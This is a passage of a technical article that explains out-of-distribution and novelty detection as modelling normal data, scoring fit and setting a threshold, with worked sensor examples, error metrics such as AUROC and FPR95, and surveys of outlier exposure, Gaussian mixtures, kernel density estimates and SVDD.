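# The three steps of out-of-distribution and novelty detection: modelling the data, scoring fit and setting a threshold

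## What out-of-distribution detectors share

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying when a trained system receives an input unlike its training data. Engineers use OOD detectors to monitor jet engines and hospital patients, find intrusions in network traffic, and withhold an image classifier's output in situations it wasn't trained for. Researchers study the problem under several names, often in groups that pay little attention to each other, but most methods have the same three parts: a model of the training data, a score for how badly a new input fits that model, and a threshold above which the detector flags the input.

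Out-of-distribution detection is useful because a classifier with no way to decline must assign one of its classes to every input, even an input that belongs to none of them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Suppose it has three classes: pizza, salad and soup. For any picture, the network computes one number per class, and its last layer, the softmax, turns the numbers a, b and c into positive shares that add up to 1. The share for pizza is e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c). If a selfie produces the numbers 6, 2 and 1, the classifier outputs "pizza" with a share of 98%. The shares only compare the classes with one another, and none of them stands for "not food". Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, make the same point with a classifier that can only answer "fruit"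 or "vegetable", both of which are wrong for a picture of a cat.

Why not add a fourth class, "not food"? The developers would need examples of it, and the things that are not food have little in common. In machine monitoring the trouble is worse. As Khan and Madden note, measurements of a machine in good order are cheap, while most possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them (let alone causing them) can be expensive or dangerous. Some methods do train on a collection of OOD examples, and Yang and colleagues report that these can perform much better, though the gain depends on how well the collection matches what later arrives. The usual course is to model only the normal data, meaning inputs from the distribution that the system was built for, and to treat whatever departs from them as suspect. ("Normal" in this sense has nothing to do with the Gaussian bell curve.)

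### Names for the problem

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures of cats to distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an improbable draw from the right distribution. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty because the distribution itself has gained a new region. People are often looking for anomalies, whereas they tend to discard outliers as measurement errors and need to update the model to account for novelties.

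Yang and colleagues instead distinguish five problems, based on the kind of change to detect, the number of normal classes, whether the system must also classify normal inputs, and whether all the data are available from the start.

| Problem | Normal data | What the detector should flag | Further demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | One predefined idea of "normal", without subclasses | Any departure from it | None |
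| Novelty detection | One class or several | Members of new classes | None, though users often keep the finds to learn from |
| Open-set recognition | Several labelled classes | Members of new classes | Correct labels for the known classes |
| OOD detection | Usually several labelled classes | Usually members of new classes | No loss of accuracy on the known classes |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a data set already in hand | Points unlike the majority | No separate training set |

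Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly identical here, as Yang and colleagues also say. They differ mostly in how researchers usually test them. Open-set researchers split one data set by class, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on the other four. OOD researchers treat a whole data set as normal, such as the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and use a different one, such as the house numbers in SVHN, as the out-of-distribution data.

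The methods coincide because the dog, the LaPerm and the new breed all lie where pictures of cats are rare, and a procedure that finds rare regions will find all three. Ruff and colleagues therefore call all of them anomalies. But the procedure cannot tell the LaPerm from the dog. "Out of distribution" describes where an input came from, and a detector uses only the input's position. It will therefore raise a false alarm for a normal input in a sparse region and miss a foreign one that lies among the pictures of cats.

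### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can become unfamiliar in two ways. Under covariate shift, they look different but their correct labels stay the same. The density p(x) of the inputs changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A blurred camera or a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit also causes covariate shift. Under semantic shift, some inputs, such as the selfie, are of kinds that the training labels do not cover.

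Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift. Developers normally want a classifier to handle covariate shift, because a pizza in dim light is still a pizza, and a detector that flags it discards an answer that may well have been right. But Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions. In medical imaging, for example, a hospital may want predictions only for scans just like those in the training set, and would want any others flagged. Whether the dim pizza counts as OOD therefore depends on the application and can't be determined from data alone.

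Detectors that use only the inputs cannot detect concept shift, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a change in the definition of a label while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. If a bank redefines fraud, for example, the payments look exactly as they did before.

Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the normal data, from far OOD inputs, which clearly do not. How near an input is depends on the features used to describe it. For example, Ruff and colleagues show a white cat whose pixels are closer to those of a dog than to those of the other cats.

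### The three steps

In formal terms, a detector of the common type works as follows.

1. The developer fits a model to the reference data, a sample x₁, …, xₙ of normal inputs.
2. For each new input x, the detector computes a score s(x), with higher scores for worse fits.
3. The detector flags x if s(x) > t, where t is the threshold.

This matches Ruff and colleagues' probabilistic definition of an anomaly. Let p⁺ be the density of the normal data, which is higher where normal inputs are more common. The anomalies are the points x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some cutoff τ. Setting s(x) = −log p⁺(x) and t = −log τ gives the rule above. Taking the negative logarithm reverses the order of the densities, so a density below τ becomes a score above t. The two definitions differ only for points exactly on the cutoff. A distance or an error would work just as well as the negative logarithm if it put the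 inputs in the same order.

The definition is useful only if normal inputs fill a small part of the space of possible inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. Formally, there is some τ for which the region with density above τ is non-empty and small in volume. The region need not contain every possible normal input. For example, a standard Gaussian variable can take any real value, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Anomalies may lie anywhere. If normal inputs were spread evenly over the whole space, the density would be the same everywhere and no cutoff could separate some inputs from others.

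The assumption also ties the threshold to an error rate. If the detector accepts the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the normal data, the remaining share α falls outside and triggers false alarms, so choosing α sets the false-alarm rate. This holds if the density is right, but the developer nearly always has only an estimate of it from the reference data. Estimating a whole density takes a lot of data, so some methods instead learn the edge of the region directly, which fits the model and the threshold together.

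The software library scikit-learn has the steps built into its interface, which scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* guide describes. One of its detectors, EllipticEnvelope, fits an ellipse to the central mass of the data:

```
detector = EllipticEnvelope(contamination=0.05).fit(X_reference)
quality = detector.score_samples(X_new)   # higher means a better fit
labels = detector.predict(X_new)          # 1 = accepted, -1 = flagged
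```

The library's `fit` method carries out the first step, `score_samples` computes the scores, and `predict` compares them with a threshold, which the user adjusts through the `contamination` parameter. The scores have the opposite sign to s(x). In the library's terminology, outlier detection means that the training data already contain outliers, and novelty detection means that they are clean. By default, its Local Outlier Factor method, which compares the density around a point with the density around the point's neighbours, evaluates only the data it was fitted to. Users who switch it to novelty detection must apply it only to new data, because it gives wrong results on the training points.

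### Where the scheme comes from

No one person seems to have invented this approach. Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the 19th century. In the neural-network literature, two papers from 1994 already contain the essentials. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which deals with monitoring oil flow in pipelines, identifies novel inputs as an important source of error when a trained network is in routine use. It describes a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and examines how the reliability of the network's outputs varies with novelty. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko modelled a system's normal states with several Gaussian components, set a novelty threshold on the model, and used the result to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

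Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite Bishop for the idea in its plainest form: fit a density to the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever that density is low, since the classifier has probably met too few examples there to be reliable. (They then report that the plan can fail badly with modern density models.)

Later papers made the common structure more explicit. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, describe a "model of normality" and call an input abnormal if its density falls below a preset threshold κ. Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues (2014), in *A review of novelty detection*, also start by modelling the normal training data, for cases where there are too few abnormal examples to model. Ruff and colleagues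 state the definition in terms of density regions and show how older methods and deep neural networks fit into it. Yang and colleagues extend the family to the five problems in the table and sort the methods by whether they rely on a classifier, a density, a distance or a reconstruction. Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues (2021), in the background section of *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours*, cite a 2009 survey of anomaly detection by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar and list the three steps outright (model, measure of fitness, decision rule), though they say only that detection needs "one or more" of them.

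### An example with two sensors

Two sensors on one machine are enough to show how the steps depend on each other. Suppose that each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, that the readings are Gaussian, and that they have a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean while allowing for the spread of the data in each direction. For two readings x₁ and x₂ with correlation ρ it is

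d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For Gaussian data, −log p(x) equals ½d² plus a constant, so this distance ranks inputs exactly as the density does.

Both sensors read high together at the point (2, 2), as they often do, while at (2, −2) one reads high and the other low. An engineer who assumes the sensors are independent sets ρ to 0 and gets d² = 4 + 4 = 8 for both points. With the correct ρ of 0.9, d² is (8 − 7.2) / 0.19, or about 4.2, at (2, 2) and (8 + 7.2) / 0.19 = 80 at (2, −2). Under the correct model, about one normal reading in eight lies at least as far out as (2, 2), and the density at (2, −2) is some 10¹⁶ times lower than at (2, 2).

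If the model is right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold of 5.99 for 5% false alarms and 9.21 for 1%. The correct model accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2) at either threshold. The independent model flags both points at 5.99 and accepts both at 9.21. No threshold can separate them under this model, because their scores are equal.

The wrong model also raises the false-alarm rate, but a later step can correct this. The model's scores do not follow the chi-squared distribution, so the threshold of 5.99 produces false alarms on about 8% of normal readings instead of 5%. An engineer who scores a fresh sample of normal readings will notice this and can raise the threshold to about 7.4, which brings the rate back to 5%. Even with the new threshold, the detector cannot tell the two points apart.

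Principal component analysis (PCA) models the data quite differently but would also have found the contradiction. It finds the few directions along which the data vary most and rebuilds each input from those alone. With one direction kept, it would choose the diagonal on which the two sensors agree. The point (2, 2) lies on that line and is rebuilt without error, while (2, −2) is rebuilt as (0, 0), with a squared error of 8. The intrusion detector in *ACORN-IDS* (2026) fits PCA to features of clean network traffic, uses the squared reconstruction error as the score, and sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score on a held-out 20% of the clean data. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, about 2.3% of harmless traffic would exceed that threshold.

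### Counting the errors

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, those with s(x) > t, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag, those with s(x) ≤ t. Raising the threshold t reduces false alarms but increases misses. A fresh sample of normal data is enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but Khan and Madden point out that normal data give no information about how many outliers the detector will miss. Estimating the miss rate requires finding or inventing outliers, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well they are chosen.

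The miss rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. FPR95 does depend on a threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, or the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

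In the two-sensor example, suppose that a wiring fault connects the second channel to an unrelated machine of the same type. Each reading still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the two are no longer correlated. With the correct model, the detector has an AUROC of 0.76 and an FPR95 of 54%. It ranks readings fairly well, but at a 5% false alarm rate it misses more than half of the faulty ones, because two unrelated sensors often agree by chance. With the independent model, the AUROC is 0.56 and the FPR95 is 97.5%, whereas flagging 5% of all readings at random would miss only 95% of the faulty ones. So a detector can have an AUROC slightly above chance and still do worse than chance at the threshold in use.

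FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which inputs count as positives. Much of the OOD literature, including Yang and colleagues, uses normal inputs as the positives, as does Khan and Madden's table of outcomes. A true positive is then a normal input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. Hodge and colleagues, writing for safety engineers, instead phrase a model requirement with OOD inputs as the positives, and the 2.3% "false-positive rate" in *ACORN-IDS* is a rate of false alarms. A 5% limit on false positives may therefore apply to either false alarms or missed OOD inputs, depending on the document. AUROC is the same under both conventions as long as the score changes sign along with the labels, but the area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, is not.

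## Choosing the reference data and the representation

Before fitting a model, a detector's developer chooses which inputs will serve as examples of normal and which numbers will describe each input. Every later step depends on these two choices. If the engineer in the two-sensor example had recorded only the first sensor, no model could have separated (2, −2) from (2, 2), because the first sensor reads 2 at both.

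### Intended conditions, covered data and learned region

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called "normal". The first is the set of conditions that engineers specify for a system, known as its operational design domain. The second is the data that developers collect, which cover part of those conditions. The third is what the trained model has learned, which leaves out some of what the data cover.

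For a traffic-sign detector in cars sold in Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the intended conditions. A European sign lies inside them but can still be unfamiliar to the model. The sign may be rare and appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data do cover, for instance because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

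A flag on the rare sign is a false alarm according to the specification, but it is useful because the model would probably have misread the sign. The sign in the learning gap is harder to catch. It is in the reference data, so a detector fitted to that data will accept it, even though the model has not learned to read it properly. Hodge and colleagues note that developers can build a separate detector around a model to catch such inputs, but it then has to predict the model's mistakes as well as recognise unfamiliar data. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, its intended conditions cover the whole world, so the only possible gaps are in the data and in the learning.

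### Errors in the reference data

For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues want data that are complete, relevant, accurate and balanced. Complete data cover all the intended conditions. But some normal situations are too dangerous, expensive or rare to record, and the detector will raise false alarms when they occur. Raising the threshold enough to accept these situations would also accept every anomaly that scores no higher. The developer may not notice the problem, because a calibration sample collected in the same way lacks the same cases and so underestimates the false alarm rate.

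Relevant data contain nothing from outside the intended conditions. Anomalies in the reference data can make the detector miss similar ones later. Suppose that an unnoticed fault produced 10% of the reference readings in the two-sensor example, half of them at (2, −2) and half at (−2, 2). This raises the variance in the direction in which the sensors disagree from 0.1 to 0.89. The squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, −2) therefore drops from 8 / 0.1 = 80 to 8 / 0.89 ≈ 9.0, just below the threshold of 9.21 for 1% false alarms, so the detector accepts the fault.

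Setting the threshold on clean data can still compensate for contaminated reference data. Under the contaminated model, only 1% of clean readings score above 7.5, so an engineer with a clean calibration sample would put the threshold there and catch the fault. If the calibration sample also contains the fault, the threshold rises. With 20% contamination, the engineer would miss the fault even with clean calibration data, because it scores 4.8 and the 1% threshold is 8.4.

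Wrong labels harm detection less directly, because many detectors take their features or scores from a classifier, and mislabelled training data make both less reliable. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 such detectors in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels for photographs of objects and clothing. Four sets were clean, six contained real labelling mistakes, and twelve contained simulated mistakes at the same rates. With three random starts and two stopping points for each combination, this made 396 classifiers. They tested every detector with every classifier on seven OOD data sets, including images of house numbers, textures, satellite views and food.

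With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by over 5%. With 40% wrong, the best AUROC for the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's largest softmax probability, fell from 91% to 82%. The best AUROC for the detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance between network features fell from 96% to 87%. Overall, detectors based on distances between features held up best. But these best results are for the most favourable network in each case, and two of the stronger detectors often did worse than chance on the other kinds of network.

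Most of the detectors confused OOD images with normal images that the classifier had misclassified. For the softmax score, the median AUROC for telling these two groups apart was about 0.5, and only four of the 20 detectors reached 0.6. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists threats to a classifier that help explain this confusion. An input may lie near the boundary between two classes, in a region with many wrong labels or little training data, or in a class absent from training. Any of these can lower the classifier's confidence, so a user can't identify the cause from low confidence alone. A user who only wants to withhold wrong answers may not mind the confusion, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether a detector should let misclassified normal images pass.

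Finally, the proportions in the sample can differ from those in later use. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 1% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 5% of the calibration images show night, the measured false alarm rate is about 2.5%, but in a car driven at night half the time, the rate is 15.5%. Hodge and colleagues describe similar cases, such as a car designed for American roads that its owner imports to Britain, and a hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients. The mismatch can exist on the first day of use, before any drift.

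### Four ways to describe an input

The simplest representation is the raw input, such as pixels or sensor readings. It discards nothing, but closeness in pixels can have little to do with what a picture shows, as in the earlier example of the white cat that resembled a dog.

Hand-made features are measurements that an expert has chosen. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, illustrate them with Fisher's measurements of iris flowers. If the normal data are the species versicolor and virginica, flowers of a third species, setosa, are obvious outliers because their petals are much shorter. The method detects setosa because the features include petal length, but it would miss a new species that differed only in colour.

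For images, developers more often use the internal features of a neural network, usually the values in the layer just before its output. The network may be a classifier trained on the task itself or a large model that others trained on much broader data. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues tried the second option in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), using CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They compared each test image with two captions, one naming the normal class and the other reading "a photo of something", and used the probability that CLIP assigned to the second caption as the score. With no further training, this method had an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on a collection of bird species. On handwritten digits it reached only 59.0%, while a small network trained only on normal digits reached 97.6%.

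CLIP was trained on 400 million images, which probably included many of the "unseen" classes in the test, so its good results may not carry over to truly new classes. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern themselves, but note that when CLIP's developers removed overlapping data in their own tests, performance dropped only slightly on average.

### Discarding too much and keeping too much

A model scores an input x using its representation φ(x). If a normal input x and an anomaly x′ have the same representation, φ(x) = φ(x′), every model gives them the same score. In the two-sensor example, the correct model separated two points that the wrong model scored alike. Changing the model can't help here, because the representation doesn't contain the difference between the inputs.

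Training does not reward a classifier for keeping more information than it needs to choose among its classes, so it may discard other differences between inputs. Garrepalli (2022) points out in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that choosing among k classes takes only about log₂ k bits, which is less than three bits for six classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, for example, that a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats.

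To find out how much information about new classes a network had discarded, Garrepalli trained an "oracle", a second classifier that learns to tell new classes from known ones using the network's features and examples of the new classes. If the oracle succeeds where an ordinary detector fails, the features contain the information but the detector's score doesn't use it. The best ordinary results came from a network trained both to classify and to reconstruct images. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four new classes, this network's best score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.983 for the oracle. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 new classes, the AUROCs were 0.724 and 0.828. Retraining the network with the new classes included raised the oracle's AUROC on CIFAR-100 only to 0.857.

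Detection errors on CIFAR-10 were mostly due to the score, while on CIFAR-100 even the oracle made many mistakes. The oracle is fitted with examples of the classes it must detect, so a detector fitted only to normal data may never come close to its performance. Reconstruction helped only when combined with classification. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 purely to reconstruct images gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.61.

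*No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) uses a simple model to explain why a representation shouldn't keep everything. Each normal input consists of d independent Gaussian attributes with mean 0 and variance 1. An anomaly is the same except that its first attribute is shifted by Δ. The score is the squared length of the input, ‖x‖², which ranks inputs by their density under the normal data.

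1. For normal inputs, ‖x‖² has mean d and variance 2d.
2. For anomalies, the mean is d + Δ², so the shift adds Δ² however many attributes there are.
3. The spread of the normal scores is √(2d), which keeps growing with d.
4. The gap between the groups, measured in units of that spread, is therefore Δ² / √(2d), and it shrinks towards zero.

With a shift of four standard deviations and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 98% of the anomalies if it uses only the shifted attribute. With 100 attributes it catches about 29%, and with 10,000 about 6%, barely more than the 5% it would catch by flagging inputs at random. The irrelevant attributes also cause the false alarms, since a normal input with slightly unusual values for several of them gets a high score.

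The model overstates the difficulty of detecting anomalies that differ in many attributes at once, which would become easier to detect as d grew. But Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. They modelled healthy patients and tried to detect diabetes, adding eight attributes in order of relevance. Detection improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with each one after that.

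They also tested image features from several pretrained networks. For each set, they compared a score based on the distance to the nearest normal images with a linear classifier whose training data included anomalies. The table gives AUROCs in percent for DINO, a network pretrained without labels.

| What is unusual about the anomaly | Distance to normal images | Classifier trained with anomalies |
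|---|---|---|
| Model of car | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Elevation of the camera | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Identity of a face | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Style of beard | 60.6 | 94.2 |

The features contain information about beards and expressions, but other differences between faces obscure it. *No Free Lunch* attributes the good results for objects to the pretraining data's bias towards object categories.

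*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. But nobody knows in advance which attribute that will be, and a wrong guess makes detection worse. When Reiss and colleagues fine-tuned a network on labels for facial expression, its AUROC for an unseen expression was 70.8%. When they used labels for identity instead, it was 55.3%. Training a network to ignore a change also prevents it from detecting anomalies that consist of that change. For example, a network trained to treat mirrored images as equivalent can no longer detect an object that is the wrong way round.

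### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors built on a classifier's features can find new classes even though those features discard so much. One of the best simple scores is the largest of the classifier's logits, the numbers it computes for each class before the softmax. The detector flags an image if this score is low. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that this works mainly because the image lacks familiar features, and hardly at all because the network detects anything new.

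The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the network's features, Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ. Each feature zⱼ responds to some pattern that helped separate the training classes, such as a wheel or an ear. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features with positive weights respond and every logit tends to be low. On this account, detecting the object doesn't require a feature for whatever makes it new.

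In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated an average of about ten features above a fixed level, while images of the other four classes activated about six. To check that the missing features describe the object and not its background, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in photographs of known classes and recorded which features changed. Among 857 images of new classes, they examined the one whose highest logit was lowest. Features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for 6.2 of its total shortfall of about 7.5. Across all 857 images, such features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

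The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested:

- The largest logit should work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on extra classes should produce more informative features and so improve detection. With ten known and ten new CIFAR-100 classes, training on the 80 others as well raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

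The first result is weak support, since it would also follow from Reiss and colleagues' argument about irrelevant attributes. It also seems to contradict Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who found the Mahalanobis distance among the best scores. The results probably differ because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested against house numbers and textures, whereas Dietterich and Guyer used new classes from the same image collections, which are much nearer to the normal data. The feature counts and the blurring experiment are more direct evidence about the mechanism, though the detector in the blurring experiment was poor to begin with, at 0.67.

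If the hypothesis is right, the representation will cause certain errors. A half-hidden car will cause a false alarm. A strange animal beside an ordinary car will go undetected, because the car activates all the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest avoiding this by locating the objects first and scoring each separately. A new class that shares most of its features with a known one will also look familiar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confidently mistake new categories for the training categories they closely resemble.

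### Training with example outliers

Developers can also show the network what to treat as foreign. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, they train a classifier on normal images as usual and add a collection of other images, for which it should spread its softmax shares evenly over the classes. For a normal image x with label y, an outlier x′ and C classes, the training loss is

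L = −log p_y(x) − λ · (1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′),

where p_c is the share for class c and λ sets the weight of the outliers. For the selfie that the food classifier called pizza with a share of 98%, the sum in the second term, with its minus sign and divided by C, comes to 3.02. It would be smallest, at log 3 or about 1.10, if pizza, salad and soup each had a third.

An alternative to outlier exposure is an explicit OOD class, like the "not food" class above. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two methods on plant diseases. It treats the extra class as a rough upper limit on what is achievable, because that method assumes there are labelled examples of the OOD inputs the model will later receive. Outlier exposure is supposed to generalise to kinds of OOD input that were not in the collection.

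Training with outliers can work well even when there are few of them. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal and tested against the other 29. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate the normal class from outliers taken from ImageNet classes that did not appear in the test. The classifier reached an AUROC of 97.7%, against 85.7% for the best earlier method, and needed only 64 random outlier images to beat that method.

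Their explanation is that a single photograph contains patterns at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape, and so provides many examples of what is not normal. When they blurred the 64 outliers to remove the fine detail, the classifier's performance dropped quickly. On handwritten digits, however, a method that draws a tight boundary around the normal data did better than the same classifier at every level of blurring.

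A follow-up by Liznerski and colleagues found limits to this result. Against a stronger baseline, the classifier needed about 256 outliers. When there are few outliers, the choice of images also matters. On ten ImageNet classes, the tight-boundary method reached 79.3% with a single outlier selected by a search that used the test results. The worst single outlier left the ordinary classifier at 26.3%, far below chance. Random photographs helped little in finding defects in manufactured goods such as screws and bottles. With them, the tight-boundary method scored around 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while the best method without such outliers scored around 99%.

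This fits Reiss and colleagues' account of why outlier exposure works, which is that the network learns from the outliers which attributes to use and which to ignore. It can therefore start from a rich representation without being overwhelmed by irrelevant detail. Their account also explains why the gain depends on how well the training outliers match the real ones. If the real anomalies are small scratches on screws, for example, learning to tell screws from lorries does little to help the network detect them.

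*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) identifies a further obstacle to transfer: the network tends to learn the covariate shift between the normal and outlier collections. For instance, if one collection has sharper images, the network can separate the two by sharpness in training, but sharpness may be useless afterwards. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions needed for near-OOD inputs, and that accommodating many kinds of outlier in the classifier can reduce its accuracy on normal inputs.

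The problem remains hard even when both collections come from the same source, which should remove the first obstacle. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers, and tested on separate OOD data sets. At a false alarm rate of 5%, standard outlier exposure missed 69% of the OOD images. The paper's own variant missed 64% and classified normal images slightly more accurately, but its AUROC was lower (81% against 86%).

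## Fitting a model of normal data

After choosing the reference data and the representation, the developer fits a model. The model can misdescribe the normal data for two reasons. Approximation error arises when the chosen family of models can't express the true distribution. The engineer who assumed that the two sensors were independent made this error, and a million more readings would not have removed it. Estimation error arises when the sample is too small to identify the right member of the family. An engineer who allowed for a correlation but had only ten readings might estimate it at 0.8 instead of 0.9, and more readings would fix that.

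More flexible model families usually reduce approximation error and increase estimation error. A held-out sample of normal data helps tell the two apart. If the model fits both the reference data and the held-out sample badly, the family is probably too rigid. If the model fits the reference data much better than the held-out sample, the family is probably too flexible for the amount of data.

### Gaussians and mixtures

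A single Gaussian describes normal inputs as one elliptical cloud. To fit it, the developer computes the mean and covariance matrix of the reference data, which are all the model stores. For 10 features, that is 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. The fit is quick and needs little data, but the model fails when the data form a curved cloud or several clusters.

Suppose a sensor reads about −5 when a machine idles and about 5 at full load, with a variance of 1 in each state, and the machine spends half its time in each. A single Gaussian fitted to these readings has mean 0 and variance 26, so 0 counts as the most normal reading, even though the machine almost never produces it. The true density is about 134,000 times higher at 5 than at 0.

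A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, each with its own weight, mean and covariance:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), where the weights πₖ sum to 1.

Two components describe this machine exactly. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between working out how much of each point to attribute to each component and recomputing each component from the points attributed to it. Different starting values can lead to different solutions. The developer also has to choose the number of components. Separate states merge if there are too few, as they did above, and a component can shrink around a handful of points if there are too many.

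### Kernel density estimates and the cost of dimension

A kernel density estimate assumes only that the density is fairly smooth. It places a small bump on every reference point and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ),

where K_h is usually a Gaussian with standard deviation h, the bandwidth. Apart from choosing h there is nothing to fit, but the model has to store the whole reference set and compare each new input with it. If h is too small, normal inputs that fall between reference points cause false alarms. If it is too large, the estimate spreads into regions with no normal data. A single bandwidth also suits tight and loose clusters badly, as Ruff and colleagues show with two crescents of different sizes.

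With enough data and a shrinking bandwidth, this method can approximate almost any density, so its main weakness is estimation error. Ruff and colleagues note that the sample needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. A simple case shows how fast. Let the true density be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and measure the error of the estimate at the centre as a fraction of the true value. With a Gaussian kernel, the mean squared error is

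(1 − (1 + h²)^(−d/2))² + (1/n) · [(h²(h² + 2))^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)].

The squared bracket is the bias from smoothing, and the rest is random variation between samples. The table gives the smallest n that brings the total down to 0.1 (a typical error of about 32%) at the best value of h.

| Number of features | Reference points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
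| 20 | about 19 trillion |

The density is also easiest to estimate at the centre. Further out, where a detector has to place its boundary, there are fewer points, so the relative error is larger.

The reason is that in many dimensions hardly any points are close to each other. If ten features each range from 0 to 1, a cube that fills 1% of the space has sides of length 0.63, so even a small "neighbourhood" covers most of the range of every feature. A fitted Gaussian avoids the problem by assuming the shape of the distribution. In ten dimensions it reaches the same accuracy at the centre with fewer than 200 points, if the data are Gaussian.

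### Learning one boundary instead of a density

A detector with a fixed threshold uses only one contour of the density. Ruff and colleagues point out that estimating the whole density amounts to estimating the contours for all thresholds and then discarding all but one. Many errors in the estimated density don't change the detector's decisions. If the true density at some point is twenty times the threshold, the detector still accepts the input when its estimate there is 50% too high. A method that looks for one boundary can therefore work with less data, because it only has to be accurate near that boundary.

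Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for a small ball that contains most of the reference data. It chooses the centre c and the radius R to minimise

R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²).

The first term keeps the ball small, and the sum adds a penalty for each point outside it. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of reference points that end up outside:

1. Suppose that m of the n points lie outside the ball.
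2. Raising R² by a tiny amount δ adds δ to the first term and takes mδ/(νn) off the penalty.
3. If m/n were greater than ν, the saving would exceed the cost, so a larger ball would be better.
4. At the minimum, therefore, m/n is at most ν.

The same reasoning with a slightly smaller ball shows that at least a fraction ν of the points lie on or outside the boundary. With 1,000 reference points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points lie outside the boundary, and at least 50 lie on or outside it.

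The one-class support vector machine looks for a plane that separates the data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. It minimises

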